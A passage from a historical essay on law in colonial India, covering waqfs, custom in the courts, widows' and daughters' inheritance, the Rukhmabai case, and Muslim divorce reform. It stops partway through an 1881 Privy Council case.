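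The 1913 Act did not clearly cover existing endowments. In 1916 the Privy Council considered a waqf that two brothers in the Tanjore district had created in 1893. Lord Atkinson (1916), in *Mutu K.A. Ramanadham Chettiar v. Vada Levvai Marakayar*, accepted that the brothers had probably believed that a perpetual gift to their families was charitable under Muslim law. He said that there was "a good deal of authority" for this view, especially among the earlier writers, and that the Act had brought the law into line with them. But he considered the Privy Council bound by its own decisions. He still upheld the waqf, because its charities had the first claim on the income, even though the family would receive about 900 of the 1,500 rupees it produced each year.

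The Mussalman Wakf Validating Act, 1930, extended the earlier Act to waqfs created before 1913. It did not affect rights people had already acquired, so buyers who had won their cases under the old rule kept their land.

### What the Act fixed

The 1913 Act mainly benefited families with land to protect. Under a deed like the one from 1868, the poor received nothing as long as the family survived, and creditors lost the protection the Privy Council had given them. The official statement had promised safeguards against fraud on creditors, but the Act's five sections contain none. A founder could also restrict the income to his sons, as one of Ameer Ali's own authorities acknowledged.

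The Act also settled a dispute among jurists by adopting Abu Yusuf's opinions over al-Shaybani's. It let a Hanafi founder live on the endowment's income and accepted an implied gift to the poor. Indian Hanafis already followed Abu Yusuf on these points, so little changed at the time. But a judge who later saw founders using waqfs to avoid their debts could no longer turn to al-Shaybani's stricter view, as a qadi might have done. The Act had restored the Muslims' rule as a statute, so only a legislature could now adapt it.

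The English idea of charity remained in Indian law after the 1913 Act overrode the 1894 ruling. In the 1950s the state of West Bengal took over large landed estates, and in *Fazlul Rabbi Pradhan v. State of West Bengal* the managers of two waqf estates contested orders to give up their land. India's Supreme Court held that the Act had made family waqfs valid without changing the meaning of "charity", so a gift to one's own relatives, even if pious, was still not charitable in law.

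India's Parliament returned to family waqfs in *The Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025*. Under section 3A(2), creating one must not deny inheritance rights to the founder's heirs, "including women heirs". The Ministry of Minority Affairs (2025) explains that women must receive their shares before anyone dedicates the property. The section does not specify how this would work, and it is hard to see how it could, because nobody knows who a person's heirs will be until he dies. If the courts apply the section strictly, a family waqf will no longer be much use for keeping an estate whole. The Supreme Court suspended parts of the Act in September 2025 but refused to suspend all of it. It will hear the constitutional challenges on 21 January 2027, according to *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

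## Did recognising custom keep the law flexible?

In 1868 the Privy Council told judges in India that proven custom could override a written text. The case concerned Ramnad, an estate in the far south so large that it resembled a small kingdom and passed whole to a single heir. Yet in 1894 the Council gave little weight to the way Muslim families had long settled their land.

### The widow of Ramnad

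Ramasamy, the zamindar of Ramnad, died in 1830, leaving a young widow, Parvata, and two small daughters. Both daughters died before her. In 1847 she adopted her sister's younger son as her husband's heir and invited the collector to the ceremony. Two years later the Board of Revenue declared the adoption invalid, so the government would take the estate when she died.

The dispute was over whether a widow in southern India could adopt a son for her dead husband with his relatives' consent, if he had never authorised it himself. Nobody disputed the ceremony. A verse by the ancient sage Vasishta forbids a woman to adopt without her husband's assent, and jurists read it differently. In Mithila, in the north-east, they apparently required his assent at the time of the adoption, so a widow could never adopt. In Bengal, a husband could give permission while alive for his widow to adopt after his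 death. Jurists in western India thought the verse applied only while he was alive.

In *The Collector Of Madhura v. Mottoo Ramalinga Sathupathy*, Colvile gave the Privy Council's judgment upholding the adoption. He began with Colebrooke and Strange, "two of the highest European authorities", who both thought the relatives' consent was enough. He then searched the Sanskrit works for good reason to think them wrong, and found at least one respected southern treatise that agreed with them. He wrote that a judge had to ask both what the local school had accepted and whether usage had sanctioned it, because "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of the law".

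The evidence of usage in the case consisted of pandits' opinions, one Madras decision of 1858 and some French rulings on the law of the south. Colvile treated a pandit's opinion as good evidence that a doctrine was still alive if it agreed with the translated books, but thought a judge could reasonably reject it if it conflicted with them. So custom could defeat a text in principle, but a pandit who reported a custom contrary to the translations might not be believed. The ruling didn't test the principle, because Colvile had found a text that supported the widow.

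### What a custom had to prove

A custom had to be ancient, certain enough for a judge to apply, reasonable, and not immoral or harmful to the public. It also could not contradict a statute. These tests came from English law, in which "ancient" meant dating back to the reign of Richard I in the twelfth century. Perry, in *Cases Illustrative of Oriental Life*, a collection of his judgments as chief justice at Bombay, thought it "simply absurd" to ask this of an Indian custom, but he still required one older than anyone could remember. More than a century after Perry began hearing such cases, Fazal Ali (1952), in *Thakur Gokalchand vs Parvin Kumari*, relaxed the test a little further for India's Supreme Court. The court required that people had followed the custom for so long, and so invariably, that they had clearly accepted it as the rule.

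The person who relied on the custom had to prove all this, and that the custom applied to his own family. If he failed, the judge applied Hindu or Muslim law from the books. Tyabji (1914), in *Kunhambi And Ors. vs Kalanathar And Ors*, reports that the High Courts at Allahabad and Calcutta had refused even to hear evidence of customs that departed from Muslim law, because the Act governing courts there didn't mention custom. The Privy Council overruled them shortly before he wrote.

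A custom that had recently changed would almost certainly fail in court. Suppose a caste had always passed a childless man's land to his brothers, but over the past twenty years most families had begun to give it to his widow. If a widow sues, she can't show that the new practice is ancient, and her brother-in-law can't show that people invariably follow the old one. The judge may then decide by the legal texts, even if neither practice came from them.

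Judges knew about this difficulty. In rulings that the Punjab Revenue Department reproduces, Justice Addison observed that once a court found that an old custom had died out, it had to consider whether the parties should fall back on their religious law instead of a custom "which has arisen recently". Unless people had generally followed a rule for some time, he thought, "we would have to find some other name than custom" for it. His caution was understandable, because a man in a lawsuit could benefit from claiming that his community had recently changed its practice. But if courts refuse to enforce a new practice whenever someone objects, it can hardly last long enough to count as custom.

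Giving up a custom was easier than replacing it. Beaman (1915) wrote in *The Advocate General vs Jimbabai* that a Privy Council decision of 1863 allowed people who had adopted a custom to abandon it and return to their ordinary law. Recognising custom therefore preserved much variety between communities but gave a community much less room to change its own rules.

### Nelson and Innes

James Nelson thought the Madras courts didn't even preserve the variety of custom. He had served for years in the south and became district judge of Cuddapah in 1876, according to Who Was Who in Indology's *NELSON, James Henry*. In *Hindu Law at Madras*, he wrote of "so-called Hindus" and "so-called Hindu law". He argued that the High Court was imposing Sanskrit rules written by Brahmins on castes that had never lived by them.

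Canopy Forum summarises some of what he called the court's false principles. One was that a custom could not prevail unless a court had already recognised it, however long people had practised it. Others concerned the joint family and adoption by widows. He demanded a commission to find out how far people accepted Sanskrit law and what customs the castes actually followed. Courts would then apply a code based on those customs, with separate legislation for non-Brahmin castes.

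His opponent L. C. Innes, a judge of the Madras High Court, wrote the 110-page letter. Nelson complained in 1887 that Innes had concentrated on short pieces written for learned societies and almost ignored Nelson's main work, a *Prospectus of the Scientific Study of the Hindu Law*.

Innes had a point when he warned of the harm in reopening the law. But that doesn't answer Nelson's charge, because changing a rule can do too much harm even if the rule was wrong for the people the court imposed it on. The Ramnad decision offered a better defence of the courts, since any caste could now try to prove its own usage. But a poor family still had to pay lawyers and find witnesses to avoid being bound by a book it may never have heard of. Nelson's weakness was that he too lacked a survey of what people did. He seems to have assumed that if officials asked them, as officials in the Punjab had by then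 been doing for years, the answers would make a sound code.

### Asking the villages

The British annexed the Punjab in 1849. The Punjab Laws Act of 1872 required judges there to decide inheritance, marriage, adoption and similar matters by custom, and by Hindu or Muslim law only where no custom applied. This was nearly what Nelson wanted for Madras. But litigants still had to prove the custom, and they relied on records that revenue officers compiled.

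When an officer reassessed a district's land tax, he called together representatives of each tribe and asked them a list of questions. He wrote down their answers as the riwaj-i-am, or general custom. The second volume of Tupper's *Punjab Customary Law* printed statements of custom from different districts. Sir William Rattigan, a lawyer in Lahore, set out the rules in numbered paragraphs in his *Digest of Customary Law*, which the Privy Council later called "a book of unquestioned authority in the Punjab".

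The men who answered the questions owned land, and many of the questions were about who should get it. One was whether the land of a man with no sons went to his daughter or to his male relatives. The Supreme Court of India's *Mahant Salig Ram vs Musammat Maya Devi* (1955) compares the answers from Gurdaspur district. In the answers from 1865 and 1893, only male relatives within a certain degree of kinship excluded the daughter. In those from 1913, male relatives excluded her "however remote" they were.

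Kennaway, the officer who compiled the 1913 record, had consulted 22 tribes. He admitted in his preface that on many points there was no custom, and that people had told him what the custom ought to be. In an appendix he listed 56 cases in which daughters had in fact inherited. His colleague Talbot, in Jhelum district, also noticed that the more intelligent tribesmen, who usually spoke for the rest, sometimes let their opinion of what was expedient "override their knowledge of the customs as they really are".

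Rattigan's *Digest* gave male relatives priority over daughters for ancestral land, but gave daughters priority for land their father had acquired himself. So the Gurdaspur men did not simply invent the exclusion of daughters. They stated the rule more broadly each time, in their own favour, and no women were there to contradict them.

Some questions were also too complicated to answer properly. In Sialkot district, the officer asked a single question about a daughter's right to every kind of property from every kind of relative. Justice Tek Chand doubted that the men answering, most of whom had little or no education, understood what they were agreeing to. In Muzaffargarh, the officer combined the replies of all the Hindu castes into one.

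### How an answer became a rule

At first, several Punjab judges held that an entry in these records was weak evidence unless the officer had listed real cases to support it. But the Privy Council ruled in 1916, in *Beg v. Allah Ditta*, that an entry was strong evidence even without examples, and that the person who denied the custom had to disprove it. The Punjab judges moved back towards their old view in five later decisions, until a colleague pointed out that the Privy Council had expressly rejected it.

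A daughter who wanted her father's land might therefore have to find other families in which daughters had inherited, and prove it in court. Judges disagreed about how much evidence she needed. Some held that the record carried less weight when it harmed women who had been given no chance to speak, so a few examples were enough. But Addison refused to let "general remarks that daughters are not usually consulted" weaken an entry from Jalandhar.

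A new inquiry did not necessarily update the old one. In a Gurdaspur case, Addison preferred the records of 1865 and 1892 to that of 1911–12. He reasoned that if the earlier statement of custom was correct, the later one could show at most that people were abandoning the custom. Other judges thought a later record at least as good. Addison's approach stopped men from taking away a daughter's rights simply by giving the next officer a harsher answer, but it would also have stopped the courts from recognising that a community had become more generous to daughters.

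Courts still used these answers decades after they were recorded. In a case on Indian Kanoon, decided after 1960, a widow from Muktsar who had married her dead husband's brother said that custom allowed her to keep her interest in her first husband's estate. The Supreme Court relied on a record from 1915 and ruled against her.

Maya Devi did better in a dispute over the land of her father, a Brahmin from Pathankot in Gurdaspur district who had died without sons. After her mother's death in 1944, a male relative, Salig Ram, claimed the land and won in the first court. The Supreme Court found Kennaway's record unreliable because his own preface and appendix undermined it and other courts had repeatedly found its answers wrong. It let her keep the land her father had acquired himself, while Salig Ram got one ancestral holding. The court relied on another written account of custom, paragraph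 23 of Rattigan's *Digest*, to presume that daughters in Pathankot usually inherited self-acquired land, so she did not have to prove it.

According to a review in the Pakistani magazine Herald, the historian Neeladri Bhattacharya argues that the British in the Punjab rejected flexible custom in favour of a fixed code. Litigants could dispute the written records of custom, sometimes successfully, so the records weren't quite codes. But if a villager did nothing or could not afford a lawyer, the record was likely to decide his case.

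### Muslims who followed "Hindu" custom

The Khojas and the Cutchi Memons were Muslim trading communities, many of whose members had settled in Bombay. Both believed their ancestors had converted from Hinduism several centuries earlier. In 1847 Hirbae, the daughter of a Khoja merchant said to have left 300,000 rupees, claimed the share the Quran gives a daughter. Her family answered that Khoja daughters received only maintenance until marriage and the cost of their wedding. A Memon widow made a similar claim against her husband's uncles.

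Perry, who heard both cases, upheld living custom over scripture and ruled against the women. The royal charter of his court protected the "laws and usages" of Muslims, and he took this to mean the rules they actually lived by, whether or not these agreed with the Quran. He did not think it unreasonable to exclude daughters, since English law also passed land to sons before daughters. He dismissed the claims with costs.

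Perry had decided only who inherited in these disputes, though he remarked that the communities' rules were close to those of Hindus. Later judges began to presume that Khojas and Memons followed Hindu law on all questions of inheritance, so anyone who said otherwise had to prove it. Some also assumed that the two communities had the Hindu joint family, in which a man cannot leave ancestral property by will because his sons already own part of it.

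When Beaman reviewed the history in 1915, he was struck by how little evidence the courts had relied on. Four Memon men had testified to the custom in Perry's court. One of them, Abdulla Rakhia, said that Memons did not follow the Quran on inheritance, but also said, "I do not know what the Hindu law is." The courts gradually turned the practice he described into a system of law he didn't know.

By Beaman's time, Memons who came to court to prove their custom had often learned it from the courts. Suleman Abdul Wahed, a former sheriff of Bombay, testified that he had never heard of the rule about ancestral property before he moved to the city. He blamed "the Bombay Barristers, Solicitors and other like vultures". Others said they made their wills as they did because judges had put them under Hindu law. The wills themselves support this. Beaman examined about a hundred, dating from 1845 onwards,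 and the first to describe the property as "self-acquired", a term from Hindu law, was from 1878.

A witness from Malabar disagreed with Wahed, saying that the custom was older than the rulings and that his grandfather had told him about it. Beaman himself accepted that in 1847 most Memons would probably not have minded being under Hindu law. As they grew richer and more devout, many came to resent it. Seven of the wills show how some avoided it. If a Memon willed away only the third that Muslim law allowed, the courts would divide the rest by Hindu rules. So these men gave away a third and used their wills to leave the other two thirds to the heirs named in Muslim law.

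Beaman held that Memons had a genuine custom of disposing of all their property by will, but that the wills did not show they had adopted the Hindu joint family. Custom still mattered for many Muslims until the Shariat Act of 1937 began to replace it with Muslim law.

### A custom and a record of it

A custom exists because people follow it and expect others to, and it changes when enough of them stop. A record is one person's account of the custom at a particular time, based on what certain people told him. Anyone who writes down customs, as Dutch scholars also did in Indonesia, has to leave out some of the disagreement and doubt. The record can still be useful if readers know who answered the questions and whether real cases support the answers. Kennaway supplied much of this information, so the Supreme Court could tell that his record was unreliable.

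Tyabji's 1914 judgment at Madras concerned Mappilas, Muslims of the Malabar coast, many of whom followed a local system in which a man's property passed to his sister's children. Lawyers cited earlier rulings to argue that courts should presume every Mappila family in North Malabar followed this system. Tyabji refused to settle the matter by counting cases. In his view, earlier rulings could help a judge decide whether a rule was certain and reasonable enough to enforce, but whether this family followed it was a question of fact.

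He took his model from two English cases about a servant's right to leave after the first month. In 1898 the judges required proof that such a custom existed. In 1911 another court accepted it without proof, because county court judges had by then seen it proved so often. English courts could thus recognise within thirteen years a usage they had doubted, while Indian courts were requiring villagers to show that their practices were older than memory.

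Tyabji's method would have let the law change as families did, but a Mappila who wanted to know who would inherit his land could not have looked up the answer. His relatives might have had to go to court to settle which customs the family followed.

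## What happened to women's property, inheritance and divorce?

A woman in British India could keep or lose her land depending on whether the judge followed a text, a custom or an earlier ruling. In the Punjab, the written records of custom mostly favoured male relatives over daughters. Elsewhere the results were more mixed, and a single Act could help some women while taking property from others.

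### The widow's limited estate

Stridhan, "woman's property", is what a Hindu woman owns outright. She can sell it or give it away, and when she dies it goes to her own heirs, usually her daughters first. The sage Yajnavalkya counted as stridhan gifts from her parents, husband or brother, gifts at the wedding fire, a present from her husband when he took another wife, and "any other" acquisition. In the Mitakshara, Vijnaneshvara expanded the last item to include whatever she gained by inheritance, purchase, partition of the family property, seizure or finding. He said he was using the term in its ordinary sense, not a technical one. On a plain reading, a widow who inherited her husband's land owned it as fully as a man would.

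The Privy Council gave a Hindu widow only a "limited estate" in her husband's land. She held the land for life and kept the income, but she could sell it only for a recognised need, such as paying his debts. When she died, the land passed to his next heirs, called reversioners, who could challenge her sales in court.

Robson (1912), in *Debi Mangal Prasad Singh vs Mahadeo Prasad Singh*, traced how this rule grew. In 1866 a widow's lawyer relied on the Mitakshara's words about inheritance. The Privy Council preferred William Macnaghten's textbook, which said that such property was called woman's property but "does not constitute her peculium", meaning property at her own disposal. In 1867 it held that none of a husband's estate, land or movables, became his widow's stridhan. In 1878 it limited what a daughter inherited from her father, and in 1903 it limited what a woman inherited from another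 woman.

The case before Robson concerned Dulhan Sahibzad Kunwari, a widow who received a quarter of her family's property when it was divided in 1894. He admitted that the Mitakshara could mean that everything a woman owned went to her own heirs. But he thought the cases on inheritance were "a safe guide" for partition too, so her share went back to her husband's heirs.

The Privy Council's limit had precedents in Hindu legal texts. The sage Katyayana tells a childless widow to enjoy the property "with moderation" until she dies, after which the heirs take it. Two other respected treatises left inherited property out of stridhan. Still, the Privy Council could have read the Mitakshara more generously, as judges in Bombay did when they let daughters and sisters inherit outright.

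In *Patriarchy, Sexuality, and Property*, Agnes blames English law, which denied property to married women, and treats the reversioner, the heir who takes the property when the widow dies, as an English import. Katyayana's verse counts against an English origin, since it already provides for such heirs. The courts also kept recognising the older, narrower kind of stridhan, so in 1860 a Hindu wife could own property in ways that an English wife could not.

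India made Hindu widows full owners in 1956, but the limited estate survived in what is now Bangladesh. The Supreme Court of Bangladesh heard an appeal from a woman's paternal uncles, who had got the disputed land recorded in their names. They argued that under the Dayabhaga a woman takes only a limited interest in anything she inherits.

### The price of remarriage

The Hindu Widows' Remarriage Act of 1856, for which Vidyasagar had campaigned, made widows' marriages valid regardless of custom or Hindu law. But under section 2, a widow who remarried lost what she had inherited from her first husband, "as if she had then died". Brahmin widows, who could not validly remarry before the Act, could now do so if they gave up this inheritance, but few remarried.

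Many other widows had never needed the Act. *Law, custom, and statutory social reform* (Carroll 1983) estimates that about 80 per cent of Hindus were Shudras and Dalits, who generally let widows remarry. The Act's preamble acknowledged exceptions to the ban on remarriage, but section 2 referred to "any widow". A dead man's relatives could therefore claim his land from his widow if she had remarried under her caste's own custom. Carroll found that courts often sided with the relatives, so lower-caste widows lost property because of a reform meant for high-caste widows.

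The High Court at Allahabad sided with the widows, and in 1889 it let a woman of the sweeper caste keep her first husband's property after she remarried. The courts at Calcutta, Bombay and Madras generally ruled the other way. Some of their judges relied on the Act. Others relied on a verse of Brihaspati that calls a wife half of her husband's body, and reasoned that a widow inherited as his surviving half and stopped being so when she married another man. In Bombay, Justice Ranade, who himself campaigned for widow remarriage, relied in 1898 on an 1827 record of caste customs that Agnes considers hasty and haphazard.

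In *Moniram Kolita vs Keri Kolitani* (1880), the Privy Council held that a widow did not forfeit her inheritance by unchastity. In *Matungini Gupta v. Ram Rutton Roy And Ors* (1891), Petheram, Wilson and colleagues considered a widow who had renounced Hinduism and married a non-Hindu. The majority held that she had lost her first husband's estate. Justice Prinsep, dissenting, pointed out that she could have changed her religion or led a "notoriously unchaste life" and kept the estate, as long as she did not remarry.

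Relatives also had a reason to claim that a community was Hindu. In a 1920s case on Indian Kanoon, the first judge held that the Rajbansis, a people of northern Bengal, were not Hindus and that their custom let a widow take a new partner without losing her property. The Deputy Commissioner of Darjeeling reversed him, and the High Court at Calcutta agreed that ordinary Hindu law applied. Agnes reports Carroll's view that the evidence was minimal, since it showed only that some branches of the tribe had adopted certain Hindu practices. Women, by contrast, claimed to be Shudras so that the court would apply custom.

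A Full Bench at Allahabad reconsidered the question in 1932. In *Bhola Umar And Anr. vs Mt. Kausilla And Ors*, Sulaiman (1932) reasoned that "any widow", read literally, would include Muslims and Christians, so the section had to mean only the widows whom the Act had enabled to marry. He added that many people had bought land relying on his court's earlier decisions. This precedent protected women, and according to the text on Vakilsearch, a judge of the same court had followed it in 1909 although he was inclined to disagree.

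Sulaiman's colleague Mukerji answered the argument from Hindu law. He wrote that the Mitakshara lets a widow inherit without quoting the verse about half a body, and that a caste that allowed widows to remarry could never have believed in that verse. He rejected the suggestion that Hindu law punished marriage more severely than unchastity, saying that as a Hindu judge he refused "to believe that such is the Hindu law".

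At Allahabad, the relatives now had to prove that the caste's custom included forfeiture. The Patna High Court (1922) had required the widow to prove that it did not. Since custom was so hard to prove, which side had to prove it probably decided many cases. Sulaiman thought other courts were beginning to accept his reading of the Act, but a court could accept that reading and still find the same forfeiture in Hindu law. Agnes cites a Bombay ruling of 1954 against a woman from Kolhapur, a former princely state where the Act had not applied and widows had kept their property.

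The courts were only part of the reason that widows' position worsened. *Social Types*, a British-era account of Indian castes, describes Kurmi groups that prided themselves on forbidding widows to remarry and had risen in rank in Bihar. Even where custom allowed remarriage, it did not always give widows much freedom. In parts of the Punjab, families married a widow to her husband's brother to keep control of her land.

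### Rukhmabai's refusal

In the early 1870s Jayantibai, a young widow in Bombay, transferred the property she had inherited from her husband to her eight-year-old daughter, Rukhmabai, and then remarried. If she had kept it, her late husband's relatives might have claimed it under the 1856 Act. Sharma, Lammasniemi and Sarkar (2021) recount in *Dadaji Bhikaji v Rukhmabai (1886) ILR 10 Bom 301* that Rukhmabai was married at eleven to Dadaji Bhikaji, her stepfather's nineteen-year-old cousin, but stayed at home, studied, and refused to live with him. In 1884 he sued her for restitution of conjugal rights, a court order requiring a spouse to return to the marriage.

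This remedy came from English church courts. Sharma, in *Withholding consent to conjugal relations within child marriages in colonial India*, finds that Bombay's courts listed eight such suits between 1800 and 1856, none between Hindus. The Privy Council accepted in 1856 that civil courts could hear these suits from Parsis, and in 1867 that they could hear them from Muslims. A year later a Bombay court assumed that Hindus could bring them too, and in 1875 the High Court at Calcutta upheld a decree for a Hindu husband. Bhikaji's lawyers conceded that Hindu law contained no direct authority for these suits, but said it did not forbid them.

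In *Dadaji Bhikaji vs Rukhmabai*, Pinhey dismissed the claim in September 1885. He said that such suits had "no foundation in Hindu law" and that it would be "a barbarous, a cruel, a revolting thing" to force her to go. But other courts had allowed them, so he had to explain why those precedents did not apply. He said they concerned couples who had lived together and then separated, whereas Bhikaji wanted to begin married life.

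The appeal judges, Sargent and Bayley, rejected this distinction in 1886. Rukhmabai's lawyer K. T. Telang, an authority on Hindu law, argued that a wife's duty to live with her husband was religious and that her caste, not a civil court, should enforce it. The judges held that a Hindu marriage was valid without the bride's consent and that married people were bound to live together. In March 1887 another judge ordered Rukhmabai to join Bhikaji within a month or face up to six months in prison, a penalty that England had abolished for such cases three years earlier. She said she would go to prison. In July 1888 Bhikaji accepted 2,000 rupees to give up his claim. Rukhmabai later qualified as a doctor in London.

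Many people mistook this English remedy for Hindu tradition. Orthodox Hindus, including the nationalist editor Bal Gangadhar Tilak, defended it in the name of their scriptures, while European newspapers sympathised with Rukhmabai and blamed Hindu law. Nobody in court asked what her carpenter caste allowed. Agnes writes that the caste's custom let a wife dissolve her marriage. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious because the caste's marriage rules from that time are not available. They suggest that an educated family might not have wanted to remind people of its low caste.

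Women also used these suits. Sharma cites the historian Padma Anagol's figure of 727 suits to enforce restitution decrees in the Bombay Presidency between 1881 and 1885, most brought by women or the guardians of young wives. An abandoned wife could use one to press her husband to support her. Some people objected to Rukhmabai's defence because they feared other women would lose this remedy. India's Supreme Court upheld the remedy in 1984, and a new constitutional challenge followed in 2019.

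### Daughters and the Shariat Act

Many Muslim daughters lost their inheritance under customary law, as Hirbae, the Khoja merchant's daughter, had. The Muslim Personal Law (Shariat) Application Act of 1937 required courts to apply Islamic law to Muslims in inheritance, marriage, divorce, dower and several other subjects, despite any custom to the contrary. The official statement of its purpose called the position of Muslim women under customary law "simply disgraceful" and said that Muslim women's organisations had demanded the change. It also said that custom changed too often to provide certainty.

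In the earlier example of a 2,400-rupee estate, the dead man left a widow, a daughter and a brother. If he was a Hanafi whose family followed typical Punjabi custom, then under that custom the widow had the use of everything for life, after which the brother took it. If the property was a shop and some savings, the 1937 Act instead gave the daughter 1,200 rupees, the brother 900 and the widow 300. The daughter gained most. The widow owned her eighth outright but lost the use of the rest, so she may have been worse off unless her daughter supported her.

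The Act did not cover the inheritance of agricultural land. Under the constitution of 1935, only the provincial legislatures could change that, and Punjabi landowners did not want to divide their farms among their daughters. Since land was most village families' main wealth, many daughters gained little.

Anderson observes that British courts, because they preferred texts, applied orthodox Islamic law more widely and rigidly than earlier rulers had. This was better for a daughter whose relatives pleaded custom against her, although critics usually count it as damage. Roy's reading of Manu had similarly been better for widows facing the pyre.

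### Leaving Islam to leave a husband

Under Hanafi law a husband can divorce his wife by pronouncing the divorce, without giving a reason. A wife can offer him money or give up her dower in exchange for a divorce, but he has to agree. A judge can end the marriage without his consent in only a few situations, such as impotence. If he disappears, she may have to wait under the traditional rule until he would be about ninety.

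Hanafi jurists also held that a marriage ended if either spouse left Islam. Khan (2008), in *Traditionalist Approaches to Sharī‘ah Reform*, describes reports in the 1920s that some wives were renouncing Islam to escape their husbands. The older law books required the authorities to imprison such a woman until she returned to Islam and then make her remarry the same man, but no British court would do that. *The Dissolution of Muslim Marriage Act, 1939*, an overview of the later statute, reports that a court relied on an early fatwa by the jurist Ashraf Ali Thanawi to annul a marriage but ignored his requirement that the woman remarry her husband. It adds that more women then left Islam, though it gives no figures.

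Thanawi, an influential Deobandi scholar, saw these conversions as a serious problem and looked for another way for women to leave bad marriages. He consulted scholars of the Maliki school, which was dominant in North Africa, and published a long treatise in 1933. Maliki law let a wife seek release from a husband who mistreated her or failed to support her, or from one who had been missing for four years. Hanafi jurists accepted that they could borrow another school's rule in cases of real need. Much earlier, the Fatawa Ghiyathiyya had let a Hanafi qadi send a case to a Shafi'i colleague for a similar reason.

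Thanawi also had to decide who would hear these cases, because the jurists required a Muslim judge (qadi) and British India had few. He found a Maliki rule that allowed a group of upright Muslims to act where there was no qadi. He then adopted a minority Hanafi opinion that a wife's apostasy did not end her marriage. Women would no longer be able to end a marriage by renouncing Islam, but they would be able to seek a divorce while remaining Muslim.

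The Jamiat Ulama-i-Hind, an association of Muslim scholars, supported a bill based on this work, and the bill became the Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act in 1939. It replaced a section of the 1937 Act that, according to Legal Service India, had proved too narrow. A wife could now obtain a divorce on grounds including that her husband had been missing for four years, had failed to maintain her for two years, or had treated her cruelly. Leaving Islam no longer dissolved her marriage by itself. The bill's official statement of purpose justified the change by citing Hanafi jurists' permission to borrow from other schools of Islamic law.

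The jurists had asked for only Muslim judges to hear these cases, but the legislature dropped that clause. Many jurists therefore doubted that a divorce from a non-Muslim judge was valid in religious law. Even so, the wives who left Islam had pushed Muslim scholars to change a rule that trapped women. The scholars did so using methods their own tradition recognised, and the state made the new rule enforceable.

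### Were women worse off overall?

Agnes argues that colonial rule weakened women's economic position although its statutes looked progressive. The rulings on inheritance and remarriage support her. She also draws on the historian Veena Oldenburg, who thinks that Punjabi women shared in the village's land until the British registered it in men's names. That claim is harder to establish, because Oldenburg has to infer women's earlier rights from traces in records that male landowners dictated. Older custom could also be harsh on women. Sharma and colleagues note that the Peshwas, who ruled much of western India before the British, enforced extremely severe rules on women and the lower castes.

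Judges imposed many of the losses, while the clearest gains came from legislation late in British rule, after Indians had campaigned for it. The 1939 Act is probably the best example, since it gave wives remedies that Hanafi courts had not offered. The 1937 Act helped daughters, but mainly in families whose wealth was not farmland.

Nobody can total women's gains and losses, because that would require knowing what they owned before 1772 and how that changed afterwards. The surviving judgments come mostly from families with enough property to justify a lawsuit. Mukerji had before him at least eleven reported Allahabad decisions on remarried widows, spanning more than forty years. They do not show how many widows gave up their land without going to court, or kept it because no relative objected. Anagol's Bombay figures count suits, not the money women received. The gap in the evidence is just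 as large for the 1937 Act, since a daughter who let her brothers keep her share would not appear in the law reports.

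## Did the British freeze the law, or did Indians keep reshaping it?

Since about 2010, several historians have argued that Indians kept reshaping their law throughout British rule, both in and outside the courts. In the usual history of colonial law, the British laid down rigid rules that Indians had to live under. That account is hard to reconcile with a decision from January 1881, in which the Privy Council let a Muslim widow's heirs keep two villages, relying on an Indian judge who had read the Arabic law books himself.

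### The freezing thesis

The older view has several authors. Bernard Cohn concluded that the British went looking for India's ancient law and ended up giving it English law. Derrett, in a passage that Guenther quotes, wrote that the British rejected the pandit as "a professor of a living science" in favour of "more or less fossilized treatises". Scott Kugle argued that colonial courts recast a flexible Islamic jurisprudence as a fixed code. Anderson calls the colonial picture of Indian law "arrested, frozen" and connects it with the religious politics of the twentieth century. Their argument combines four claims:

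- British officials treated Sanskrit and Arabic books as codes, although Indian scholars had used them as material for argument.
- The government removed the scholars who could have corrected the judges' reading of these books.
- The resulting law changed less over time, and allowed less variety, than the law before 1772.
- This law encouraged people to see themselves as Hindus or Muslims with one fixed law each, which fed later communal politics.

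The claim about books has the most support. The evidence includes Jones's plan for a digest and the Bombay judge who thought a few English books could answer nearly any question of Muslim law. Even critics of the freezing thesis accept much of that claim. The claims about scholars, change and identity are more disputable.

### The scholars after 1864

Qadis and muftis kept working after the government abolished the courts' posts for maulvis and pandits. Lhost (2017), in *Between Community and Qānūn*, traces their work through files on the appointment of qadis in the Bombay Presidency, the Persian and Urdu registers they kept, civil court proceedings, and published and unpublished fatwas. She accepts that translation and legislation had a large influence, but thinks historians who concentrate on them see the law only from the top down.

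In Lhost's account, qadis stayed useful by learning to produce paperwork that officials could read. They drew up agreements and kept marriage registers with set columns, at Bharuch in western India and Meerut in the north. A wife who later had to prove her marriage could point to an entry. Muftis used print and the post. Lhost maps where people lived who sent questions to Kifayatullah, a well-known mufti. She also studies an office in Hyderabad that issued fatwas between about 1920 and 1950. Its files had printed coversheets and include a postcard to the office and a terse reply to its request for telegraph forms.

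Hyderabad was a princely state with a Muslim ruler, so its fatwa office can't show what muftis were able to do under direct British rule. The registers from Bharuch and Meerut are better evidence. They show that people kept consulting Muslim scholars after the government had removed those scholars from its courtrooms. However, a mufti who answered a question by post could not make a judge consider his answer, so the jurists' law could develop for decades without changing what courts enforced.

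### A law for the Parsis

The Parsis, Zoroastrians whose ancestors came from Iran, went further and obtained a law of their own. Hastings's division of the population into Hindus and Muslims left them out, and in Bombay they were often subject to English rules of marriage and inheritance that they disliked. In a 2014 book on Parsi legal culture, the historian Mitra Sharafi shows how they changed this by lobbying for two Acts, passed in 1865, on marriage and on inheritance without a will. The marriage Act set up special courts in which Parsi delegates helped to decide cases. Parsis also went to court often, and some became lawyers and judges who ruled on their own community's disputes.

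The Parsis are the clearest case of Indians making colonial law serve their purposes. But they were a small community with many rich merchants and lawyers, concentrated in the city where the High Court sat. A caste of cultivators in the Punjab had none of these advantages.

### The widow's two villages

Muslims had no special courts under British rule, but some sat as judges in the ordinary ones. *Court Case* (Siddiqui 2020) describes a dispute that the Privy Council settled in 1881. Wali-un-nissa's husband had owned ancestral land with his brother, Faiz Ahmad Khan. When her husband died, she was entitled to a quarter of his share, but at first she accepted an allowance of cash and grain. Later Faiz Ahmad Khan gave her two villages, and in return she gave up her claim to the rest. He took the villages back when she died, and her heirs sued him.

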